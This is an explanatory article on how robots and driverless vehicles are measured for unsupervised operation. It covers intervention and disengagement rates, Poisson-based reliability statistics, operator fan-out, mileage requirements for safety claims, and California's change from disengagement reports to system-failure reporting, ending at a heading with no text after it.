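# Measuring how long robots and driverless vehicles act unsupervised

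## What it means for a machine to act unsupervised

Robots and driverless vehicles are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically, without a person controlling each motion. They include robotaxis, arms that sort parcels in warehouses, and carts that carry medicines around hospitals. Nearly all still get some help from people, and engineers and regulators often judge them by how much they get.

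People testing automated cars on the road usually count disengagements, which are switches from automated to human driving made by either the system or the person in the driver's seat. Robotics laboratories more often count interventions. An intervention is any human act that the helper judges necessary to keep the machine working safely or working at all, including giving advice from a distance or setting a fallen robot back on its wheels. An intervention is critical if the machine would probably have caused damage or injury without it.

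People tend to read these counts as measures of "autonomy", a word that conflates how long a machine goes without human help, how hard a task it can finish alone, and how much harm it does. A machine can do well on one of these and badly on the other two.

### How long, how hard, how harmful

In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) scored unmanned systems on three separate axes: independence from humans, mission complexity and environmental complexity. To explain why, they gave the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but isn't considered highly autonomous. They added that the three scores could be averaged into a single index, but that it would probably be too simple to convey much.

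Huang and colleagues use separate axes for "how long" and "how hard", but have none for harm. They suggested that safety might count as part of complexity and left the matter for further work. This is a gap for machines that move among people, because a robot can cross a crowded ward without help and still knock over a drip stand.

Each question has its own measures. Those for "how long" are disengagements per mile, interventions per hour, requests for remote help per trip, and neglect tolerance, which is the time a robot stays productive after its operator stops attending to it. All but the last divide the number of events by an exposure, meaning the miles, hours or tasks over which the events were counted.

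A task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a machine can do. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, publishes a 50% time horizon for language models that write software. To calculate it, METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled human needs, then uses a fitted curve to find the length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures difficulty, not how long a model can act autonomously. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also doesn't add the lengths of short tasks together, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row still count as a one-hour task. By the same reasoning, a hospital cart that makes ten-minute deliveries for a month without help has a very short task horizon.

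Crash and injury rates belong under "how harmful", and measures from the other two families can't replace them. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on robot arms that carry out multi-step tasks. They do not accept reliability or robustness as evidence of safety unless a study links it to fewer hazards, partly because an arm can complete its task while doing something unsafe. For example, an arm that puts a cup on the right shelf but cracks it by gripping too tightly would pass many success tests.

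### Who is helping

Whether a machine counts as unsupervised depends on which human helpers one looks for. Four kinds matter here, and *Order to Adopt*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s current rules for testing driverless cars, legally defines three of them. The rules were approved in April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

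- A **safety driver** (the rules use the term "autonomous vehicle test driver") sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately.
- A **remote assistant** gives the vehicle information or advice from a distance, or sets it a new goal, when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle still drives itself.
- A **remote driver** steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle from a distance in real time.
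- An **on-site attendant** walks up to the machine and does something to it. California's rules do not define this role, but it exists. Fortune (2026) described an offer to a food-delivery worker in Atlanta of $6.25, plus $5 on completion, to close the door of a Waymo robotaxi. Passengers had been leaving doors open, and the cars could not move off until a person shut them.

Waymo and Aurora, which both develop self-driving vehicles, say their remote assistants advise the vehicles but do not drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its assistants do not watch the cars continuously. They answer specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject the answers. Aurora took a similar position in its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. It cited a 2023 industry guideline under which remote assistance cannot include the dynamic driving task, the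 standard term for the moment-to-moment work of driving, as opposed to choosing a destination. Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. They can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, the company told Markey's staff for the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The line between remote driving and remote assistance is less clear than the companies suggest. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a person who tells a car what colour the traffic light is has done part of the driving. California's rules give him a fair case. They list recognising and classifying objects among the parts of the dynamic driving task, and they define anyone who performs even part of that task in real time as a remote driver. But they also define a remote assistant as someone who supplies information when the car can't resolve a situation itself, which describes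 the traffic-light case just as well. It isn't obvious which definition should apply.

Remote advice can also cause harm. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the case to dispute the industry's assurance that the software would ignore dangerous advice. The case is also a good reason to count remote advice as an intervention, whatever the person giving it is called.

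Official categories can omit much of the help that people give these machines. The California DMV rules define a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in an active travel lane by a driverless vehicle that cannot continue driving, so that somebody must retrieve it or a human must drive it, on the spot or remotely. That definition excludes a car that needs a remote assistant's advice to get moving again, and a robotaxi waiting at the kerb for someone to close its door.

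Where a machine operates matters as much as who helps it. Every system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, places, speeds and weather its makers designed it to work in. If two companies use identical software, the one that keeps its cars off wet roads and out of the city centre will probably record fewer calls for help. Two rates are comparable only if the machines operated under similar conditions.

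### Why the driving levels do not settle it

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 5 the system can drive wherever a person could. The levels classify designs by who is supposed to do which part of the driving, rather than scoring how autonomous a vehicle is. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver, even though they are performing it badly. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) quotes the 2018 edition's statement that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". So two robotaxi fleets can both be Level 4 even if one needs help a hundred times as often as the other.

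The 2021 revision of the standard went some way towards recognising people outside the car by adding the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving", which SAE International (2021) counted among the more important changes. Even so, *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) criticises the use of levels as the only way to tell systems apart, and proposes putting the level at the start of a short code that also records the country, the type of road, the other road users and the speed. This code would make it much easier to see when two systems are doing different jobs, but it would not measure how well either system does its job.

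### A hospital robot's log

An invented example shows how the help counts work and how easily they change. A delivery robot operates in a hospital for 100 hours, and staff are helping it for 5 of them. They intervene 50 times. In 40 cases they step in as a precaution, for instance because the robot has slowed down oddly near a patient. In 8 cases the robot is stuck, and in the other 2 they stop it from hitting something.

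Four figures follow from this log:

- Interventions per hour: 50 / 100 = 0.5.
- Mean time between interventions (MTBI), which is operating time divided by the number of interventions: 100 / 50 = 2 hours.
- Operating time per critical intervention: 100 / 2 = 50 hours.
- Share of time under help: 5 / 100 = 5%.

The MTBI also depends on which hours are counted. Dividing all the operating time by 50 gives 2 hours, while dividing only the 95 unassisted hours gives 1.9. The difference is small for this robot, but it would be large for one that spent half its day being helped.

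Now the manager tells staff to wait a little longer before stepping in. Over the next 100 hours, precautionary interventions fall from 40 to 10. The robot and its software have not changed, and everything else in the log stays the same.

| | Original log | Staff wait longer |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary interventions | 40 | 10 |
| Interventions because the robot was stuck | 8 | 8 |
| Interventions that prevented a collision | 2 | 2 |
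| All interventions | 50 | 20 |
| Interventions per hour | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| MTBI | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Operating time per critical intervention | 50 hours | 50 hours |

The MTBI is now two and a half times its original value. If every intervention still takes an average of six minutes, the share of time the robot spends being helped also falls, from 5% to 2%. On a chart of quarterly progress, the robot would appear to be much better.

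The table's figures hold only if the 30 missing interventions were unnecessary because the robot would have got past each obstacle by itself. Suppose instead that in one of those cases it runs into a trolley and a nurse has to free it. The log then has 21 interventions and an MTBI of about 4.8 hours, still more than double the original, even though the robot has now had a collision. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics research, warns that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding help that a robot needs can undermine safety.

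### Two tests for a measure

The first test of any of these measures is whether the people who report it can improve the number without improving the machine. Doing so is called gaming, and a measure that makes it difficult has resistance to gaming. MTBI has very little. Gaming need not be dishonest. The manager's instruction may have been sensible, and staff who have worked beside a robot for six months will probably stop intervening at every hesitation without being told to, but MTBI rises in both cases.

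The manager could also make the robot appear more autonomous without changing when people step in. The manager could run it at night, when the corridors are empty, or count hours on the charger as operating time. The hospital could also hand the stuck cases to a remote operator whose work nobody logs. Gao and colleagues point out that leaving out human effort overstates autonomy. They ask researchers to state the denominator of every intervention rate and to report resets and assisted successes separately.

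The number of interventions also doesn't show how much work each one takes. METR (2026) argues that AI systems in general will probably fail in more complicated ways when they need half as many interventions, and that each failure will take more labour to fix. If the hospital's 20 interventions took fifteen minutes each, staff would still spend 5 hours helping, even though the MTBI had risen from 2 hours to 5.

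The other test is predictive validity, which is how well a measure forecasts the outcome that matters, in this case physical harm. Testing it requires logs from many robots, or from one robot over many periods, to see whether more interventions are followed by more collisions. Where collisions are too rare for that, researchers often use a surrogate measure, a frequent event such as hard braking, to estimate the risk of a rarer and worse one. They then need to check whether the surrogate predicts harm.

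Plausible measures can fail this check badly. Gao and colleagues describe a study called SIMPLER, which compared six versions of robot control software on three categories of task. One easy way to rank the versions was by how closely their predicted movements matched recorded demonstrations. That score had an average correlation of only 0.308 with success on real robots, where 1 would be a perfect match. Trials in a carefully matched simulator reached 0.924. The sample was small, and the study measured success at the task, not harm. But a laboratory that relied on the first score could easily have picked the wrong version, and could not have known until it ran the robot.

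A measure can pass one test and fail the other. An automatic count of battery changes would be hard to fake but presumably would not predict collisions. Critical interventions seem much more closely related to harm, and the manager's instruction did not change their number, but counting them requires someone to judge what would have happened otherwise. If a supervisor decides that one of the two near-collisions was really a precaution, the robot's figure rises from 50 hours per critical intervention to 100. Two events are also weak evidence for a rate, and the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, can be used to calculate the uncertainty.

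Counting actual collisions measures harm directly, without forecasting, and a serious collision is hard to relabel. But the hospital robot had no collisions in its first 100 hours, when staff were quick to step in, and a fairly dangerous robot could have had the same record.

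## What probability theory says about intervention counts

The hospital robot has an MTBI of two hours, but under the simplest statistical model it has only a 37% chance of running that long before somebody has to help it.

If interventions happen independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution. An intervention is then equally likely in the next minute whether the last was five minutes ago or five days ago. A National Academies report on defence systems gives the mean of the distribution as the failure rate multiplied by the total test time across all the machines. Ten robots running for ten hours each therefore provide as much evidence as one robot running for 100 hours. Roltsch (2024), a reliability engineer, writes that government and industry have used this kind of test for 50 years, and that testers "expediently assume" the constant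 rate.

### From an average gap to a chance of success

Cut a run of length t into n short slices. The chance of an intervention in any one slice is about t / (n × MTBI), so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − t / (n × MTBI))^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches a simple formula:

P(no intervention during time t) = exp(−t / MTBI)

Setting t equal to the MTBI gives exp(−1), which is the 37% above. Rearranging the formula to t = −MTBI × ln p gives the longest run that the robot has a chance p of finishing. For a 50% chance, this is 0.693 × 2 hours, or 83 minutes. For a 90% chance it is just under 13 minutes, and for 99% it is about 1.2 minutes. To have a 99% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift alone, the robot would need an MTBI of about 800 hours, 400 times its current MTBI.

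The 83 minutes is a length of running time, so it is not comparable with METR's 50% time horizon, which measures task difficulty.

### How many robots one person can look after

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a set of linked measures that, unlike MTBI, account for how long each intervention lasts. The measures are based on how effectively the robot is doing its task, for example how fast it is approaching its goal. This effectiveness tends to decline when the operator turns away, and neglect tolerance is the time until it drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort is the effort the operator then needs to get the robot going again. They preferred not to give it a unit, because most of it is thinking, and an observer can't tell whether an operator is thinking about the robot or daydreaming. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues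 (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used interaction time instead, which is easier to apply to a log.

Robot attention demand is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up: interaction effort divided by the sum of interaction effort and neglect tolerance. Its inverse, fan-out, estimates how many robots one person can operate at once. For the hospital robot's original log:

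- Neglect tolerance: 95 unassisted hours / 50 interventions = 114 minutes.
- Interaction effort, measured as time: 5 hours / 50 interventions = 6 minutes.
- Robot attention demand: 6 / (6 + 114) = 5%.
- Fan-out: 1 / 0.05 = 20 robots.

Twenty is the maximum that Crandall and colleagues derive for identical robots whose work doesn't depend on one another. Reaching it would leave the operator no spare time, and the robots would have to need help one at a time. If each of the 20 needed help 5% of the time at random, two or more would need it at once about a quarter of the time, even if no robot ever had to wait.

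Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula, so that fan-out equals neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1. If each hospital robot waited six minutes for attention, the limit would drop from 20 robots to 10. In their simulation, one person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy targets by set deadlines. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because operators didn't notice when a drone needed them. The prediction fell by 36% even in a highly automated mode, which should have kept queues short. They also cite findings that operators do markedly worse when busy more than 70% of the time, which would limit the hospital to 14 robots per person.

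These measures are as easy to game as MTBI. When the manager told staff to wait longer before stepping in, the same robot's neglect tolerance rose from 114 minutes to 294, and its fan-out rose from 20 robots to 50. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect tolerance, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also found that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which lowers its neglect tolerance. And if effectiveness means speed towards a goal, clipping a patient's ankle doesn't lower a robot's effectiveness unless it slows the robot down.

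Researchers still use the approach. *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (Richter, Oberacker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on field tests of robots for exploring the Moon, defines an "autonomy ratio" as one minus robot attention demand. The hospital robot's ratio would be 95%. In a field trial with one operator and five robots, the team could extract this ratio reliably because their software logged what each robot was doing. The operator's total working time was harder to measure, because they had to estimate it from video afterwards, and the result was noisy.

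### What two events can show

The log is also only a sample of what the robot does. Another 100 hours with the same robot, staff and corridors would produce a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time.

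For the 50 interventions, the interval for the MTBI is about 1.5 to 2.7 hours, which is narrow enough to be useful. For the 2 critical interventions, it is about 14 to 410 hours. The robot might need saving from a collision every other day or only every few weeks, and the log can't show which. If the rate stayed at two per 100 hours, there would be about a 14% chance of no critical interventions in the next 100 hours, so the manager couldn't be sure from a clean log that a software update had helped.

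A count of zero still sets an upper limit on the true rate. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing no events in time T would be only 5%. Solving exp(−rate × T) = 0.05 gives rate × T = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is 3 / T, which statisticians call the rule of three. The hospital robot had no collisions in 100 hours, so its true rate could be as high as 3 per 100 hours, or one every 33 hours.

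Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, includes questions about how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Thoroughness matters for robots too, because zero recorded collisions may only mean that nobody was looking for incidents such as a bumped bed frame.

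### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with confidence C that driverless cars do no worse, the cars must drive n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles without a death, where R is the chance of driving one mile without a death at the benchmark rate. At 95% confidence this comes to 275 million miles, the same answer as the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016 Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

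That is the easy case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when some events do occur.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no events, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
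| To show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

An estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths, which is why it takes 8.8 billion miles. The last row requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Without that requirement, 5 billion miles would be enough, but half of such tests would miss a real improvement. The closer the cars' death rate is to that of human drivers, the more miles the comparison takes. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

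The calculation assumes a constant rate per mile and treats the human death rate as exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Its benchmark covers all US driving, including motorcycles, whose death rate was about 20 times the average. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and so raise the mileage needed. Allowing for uncertainty in the benchmark would also raise it. The mileage figures are therefore closer to minimums than to forecasts.

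The mileage is impractical only for a small fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. By then, however, the public would already be exposed to any safety problems found.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND study, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would take less driving. Seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. This assumes that driverless crashes are about as deadly as human ones. A driverless car that avoids minor scrapes but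 occasionally fails to brake on a motorway could have fewer crashes than a human driver but cause more deaths.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation does not use what engineers learned about the car before the road test. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) aimed to use that knowledge without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible death rate. Few assessors could justify one, and the result depends heavily on it when a test produces no deaths. They instead used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever prior distribution fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion.

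In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers and has no view about the other 10%. The worst case puts that 10% on cars only just more dangerous than human drivers, since these are the hardest to tell from safe ones. The odds that the cars are safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the road test has to multiply them by about 2.1. Each death-free mile raises the odds very slightly. The number of miles needed is ln(2.1) divided by the difference between the death rates of the dangerous and safe cars, which comes to 69 million, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds must grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

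The road test can be shorter because of the prior, so someone has to justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement before the test begins. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple backup systems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, could provide part of that confidence. They acknowledge that how to justify such strong beliefs still needs research.

After one death, the method also requires far more driving than a standard "uniform" prior does. To support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate, it requires 3.88 billion miles rather than 1.15 billion. Much of the gap depends on Zhao and colleagues' assumption that no car's rate can fall below a floor of one death per 10^15 miles. In the worst case, a good car's rate is exactly at this floor, so even one death is very strong evidence that the car is not good. Raising the floor to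 one death per 10^12 miles would, by the same formula, cut the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles, but no feasible amount of driving could show which floor is right.

### When the rate is not constant

Real failures often come in clusters. If a broken lift or a wet corridor makes the hospital robot's 50 interventions arrive in ten short bursts of five, the MTBI is still two hours, but after a burst, the chance of 83 minutes without an intervention is about 87% instead of 50%. The log also contains only ten independent events instead of 50, so the interval for the MTBI widens from 1.5–2.7 hours to roughly 1.1–4.2. The hospital can check for clustering by dividing a long log into ten-hour blocks and counting the interventions in each. In a Poisson process, the variance of these counts should be about equal to their mean, which is 5 here. Bursts of five would raise the variance to about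 25.

An overall MTBI can also mislead when a robot works in different conditions. Suppose 45 of the interventions happen in 50 daytime hours and the other 5 in 50 hours at night. The robot then has a 41% chance of getting through a daytime hour without help and a 90% chance at night, but the overall MTBI of 2 hours implies 61% for both. Moving 30 hours of work from day to night would raise the MTBI to about 3.8 hours without any improvement in the robot.

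Evidence gathered before a software update may count for less afterwards. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million death-free miles and then gets new software or moves to a new city. If the assessor is certain that the change made nothing worse, all the old miles carry over. At 99% confidence, the company needs about 19 million more death-free miles to show that the car is as safe as a human driver. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million it needed originally, because the assessor no longer has a direct belief about the car's death rate, only a belief that it is no worse than before.

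A falling failure rate doesn't solve this problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. These models extrapolate how failure rates change as developers fix faults. The group's 2020 paper recommends such forecasts for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. The failure rate can fall overall even if some updates make the car more dangerous, and the car on the road runs the latest update. If that update has made it more dangerous, the forecast will underestimate the failure rate until failures start to accumulate.

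### Why frequent events can mislead about rare ones

A plain count also doesn't distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. Recording the type makes no difference to the amount of testing required until the monitor fails, but it can make a large difference after one failure. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can regain 95% confidence after enough further correct decisions. An assessor with the same prior beliefs who also knows the type may never regain it, because in the worst case a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. This result is extreme, and it disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. Still,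 leaving out the type can make a safety claim too optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

The same problem affects any attempt to infer injuries from interventions. The injury rate is the sum, over all causes, of how often each cause produces an event multiplied by the chance that the event injures someone. An intervention rate leaves out the chance of injury, so the most frequent causes dominate it.

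Suppose shiny floors make the hospital robot stop 30 times in 100 hours, and these stops never hurt anyone. Its sensors also miss thin tubing about once in 10,000 hours, and half of those cases injure a patient. If engineers fix the floor problem, interventions fall from 50 to 20 and injuries stay the same. Fixing the tubing problem instead would prevent those injuries but barely change the intervention count. The count may not change at all, since staff can't step in for a danger they haven't seen. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that disengagement counts omit any dangerous situation that both the car and its safety driver fail to recognise.

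A frequent event can still be a good surrogate if the number of injuries per event stays roughly constant across software versions. That ratio may not stay constant for disengagements because, according to Zhao and colleagues, safety drivers probably become less alert and slower to believe they need to take over as the software improves. Disengagements could then fall partly because drivers are missing more of the dangerous moments.

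## California's disengagement reports and why the state dropped them

From 2014 until April 2026, companies that tested automated cars on California's public roads had to report their disengagements to the DMV every year. Journalists and researchers used the reports to calculate miles per disengagement, and often ranked the companies by that figure. The DMV abolished the reports because it no longer considers them a good guide to safety. The measures that replaced them fix some of their faults but leave out some takeovers that the old rule covered.

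### What companies reported

Every company with a testing permit had to report, whether or not its cars carried a safety driver. But the former rule, section 227.50, didn't cover every switch to human driving. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited the term to three cases:

- Someone or something detects a failure of the autonomous technology.
- Safe operation requires the safety driver to take control immediately.
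- In a driverless car, the safety of the car, its occupants or the public requires someone to switch the technology off.

A safety driver who took over to park for lunch had nothing to report.

For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, whether anyone was in the driver's seat, and whether the technology, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. It also described the cause in terms a non-technical person could follow. Separately, it listed the miles each car drove in automated mode each month.

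The reporting year ran from December to November. The DMV published the reports for the year to November 2025 on 20 February 2026, so a disengagement in early December 2024 became public more than 14 months later. The delay could be even longer for new entrants, because their first report covered the period from the permit date to 30 November of the following year, which could be almost two years.

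Section 227.50 did not require companies to report a rate, so outsiders calculated miles per disengagement by dividing the sum of a company's monthly miles by its number of disengagements. The results varied enormously. In the DMV's data for the year to November 2022, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had 9 disengagements in about 863,000 miles with a safety driver, or one every 96,000 miles. Waymo had 170 in about 2.9 million miles, or one every 17,000. Apple, which has since given up its car project, had 5,982 in about 125,000 miles, or one every 21.

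Nine disengagements are too few for a precise rate, and the 95% interval for Cruise runs from about 51,000 to 210,000 miles per disengagement. But chance can't explain why Cruise's figure was more than 4,500 times Apple's. Apple's cars may have been far worse, or Apple may have tested them in harder places or counted more of its takeovers. The reports didn't contain enough information to show how much each factor mattered.

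### The miles outside the record

Companies reported 9.1 million test miles in 2023 and 4.5 million in 2024. The total for the year to November 2025 was again over 9 million, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

These totals are a poor guide to how much automated driving took place in California, because companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit. Under California DMV rules, deployment includes carrying passengers or goods for a fee, while companies can't charge for rides in test cars. The reports therefore stopped including a robotaxi's miles once it moved from testing into paid service. They also left out driving on private roads, in other states, and in simulation, as well as driver-assistance systems below SAE Level 3.

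The exemption could make a company look worse as it succeeded. Suppose a company drives 1 million test miles with 20 disengagements in a city it knows well, and 100,000 test miles with 50 disengagements in a new city. Its overall figure is about 15,700 miles per disengagement. If the service in the familiar city then becomes commercial, only the new city remains in the report, and the figure drops to 2,000 even though the cars drive no worse than before.

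The California DMV published all the companies' reports together in the same format, so people used them to compare companies, though the DMV said it had not designed them for that.

### Two accounts of what counted

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old rule, section 227.50, as much broader than its text. It says that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The definition in section 227.50 doesn't cover routine deactivations, and it covers precautionary ones only if safe operation required the driver to take over.

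The DMV may have been describing what companies did rather than what the rule required. Companies told the department that disengagements often happened for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly in cars with a safety driver. Some companies may have reported doubtful cases as a precaution, while others could have left them out and still followed the rule as they understood it.

The wording made this hard to avoid, because deciding whether safety "required" a takeover means judging what the car would have done next. Critical interventions in the hospital robot's log raise the same difficulty. A company can replay the event in simulation and leave it out of the report if the simulated car drives safely. Suppose two companies' drivers each take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. The company that reports every takeover gets 1,000 miles per disengagement, while the one that replays each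 event and decides that only 10 takeovers were necessary gets 10,000.

The DMV seems to have had this practice in mind when it wrote the new rules, because companies must now report system failures regardless of what a simulation predicts. It could have added the same requirement to section 227.50, or asked companies to list precautionary takeovers in a separate column. Either change would have addressed much of the objection to disengagements as a measure, without ending the series.

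### Routes, descriptions and cautious drivers

Even with an agreed threshold, a company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads, just as the hospital could raise its robot's MTBI by giving it more night work.

Outsiders couldn't correct for this because companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and streets.

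The written descriptions were also hard to compare. Section 227.50 required companies to mention conditions such as weather, construction and collisions, but it didn't provide a fixed list of causes. If a car failed to notice a lorry pulling out, one company could blame its perception software, while another could write that the driver took over because a lorry pulled out recklessly. Both descriptions might be true, but the second would leave out the software fault.

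The most troubling objection is that the ratio penalised cautious safety drivers, much as MTBI penalised hospital staff who stepped in early. It gave all companies an incentive to record fewer disengagements, even those that never acted on it, and some changed how they counted, as described later. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued more broadly in a 2020 essay, *The Disengagement Myth*, that the measure gave no meaningful signal of whether a car was ready for commercial service. He had a commercial interest in how the public judged robotaxis, but Cruise was also among the companies that the ratio made look good.

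### What the reports were good for

The reports had defenders. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, repeatedly cited them to argue that companies were not ready to remove the safety driver. Researchers also used them, including the group that fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements.

The disengagement reports were the only standardised public record of how often people had to take over from automated cars. Crash reports show only the failures that ended in a crash, and companies otherwise choose what to publish about the rest. For the disengagement reports, every permit holder had to fill in the same form for the same 12 months, whether or not it wanted to publish the data.

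This is a good argument for collecting the data, but a weaker one for using it to rank companies. The reports were probably most useful for following one company over several years, or for learning what kinds of situation its cars failed in. Even then, readers had to assume, without being able to check, that the company had kept the same threshold and driven on similar roads.

### From draft to adoption

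The DMV initially proposed keeping the reports and expanding them. Its draft rules, published on 25 April 2025, also added new reports on vehicle immobilizations and hard braking. The public could comment until 9 June, and the department held a hearing in San Francisco the next day. Manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies attended.

The industry was united against expanding disengagement reports. According to the California DMV's summary, companies mainly argued that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all describe a system that stops driving, and that disengagements have the weakest connection to safety because many are voluntary. Companies also said that reporting routine events would take a lot of work.

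The department agreed, and on 3 December 2025 it published a revised draft that replaced disengagements with system failures. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* repeats the industry's argument that the new measure would avoid over-reporting and draw attention to events that mattered for safety. A second revision was open for comment from 21 January to 5 February 2026, and the final rules were approved on 28 April.

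The new duties began in stages, with most of the reporting sections starting 120 days after the rules took effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA - Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a regulatory notice from a testing and certification company, gives the effective date as 28 April, so those sections start on 26 August.

| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Sending the state copies of federal crash reports | 28 April 2026 |
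| Forwarding police notices of traffic violations | 1 July 2026 |
| Reporting system failures, immobilizations, hard braking and miles travelled | 26 August 2026 |

Companies now report every month instead of every year. For example, they must submit most of September's figures by 15 October and the hard-braking figures by 30 October. This is a clear improvement on the earlier delay of up to 14 months.

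The change also seems to have left a gap of almost nine months in the record, between 30 November 2025, when the last disengagement reports end, and the start of the new ones. Companies never had to report both measures for the same period, so nobody can work out how many of the old disengagements would have counted as system failures. A low number of system failures in 2027 will therefore not show whether the cars have improved since 2025.

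### What the new rules count

The California DMV rules for testing define the four new measures as follows.

| Measure | Type of testing | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | With a safety driver | The driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Vehicle immobilization | Driverless | The car stops in an active travel lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it |
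| Hard braking | Both | The system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more |
| Miles travelled | Both | The miles each car drives in automated mode, listed separately for the two types of testing |

According to the department's February 2026 summary of its proposals, companies would also have to report system failures, immobilizations and miles travelled for deployed vehicles. This would bring paid robotaxi trips into the record for the first time. The summary limited hard-braking reports to testing.

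The numbers matter to companies for more than publicity. A company applying to deploy a Level 4 system, for instance, must list its immobilizations and hard braking events from the previous 12 months in its application. That gives it a reason to keep the counts low, by improving its cars or by reading the definitions narrowly.

### System failures

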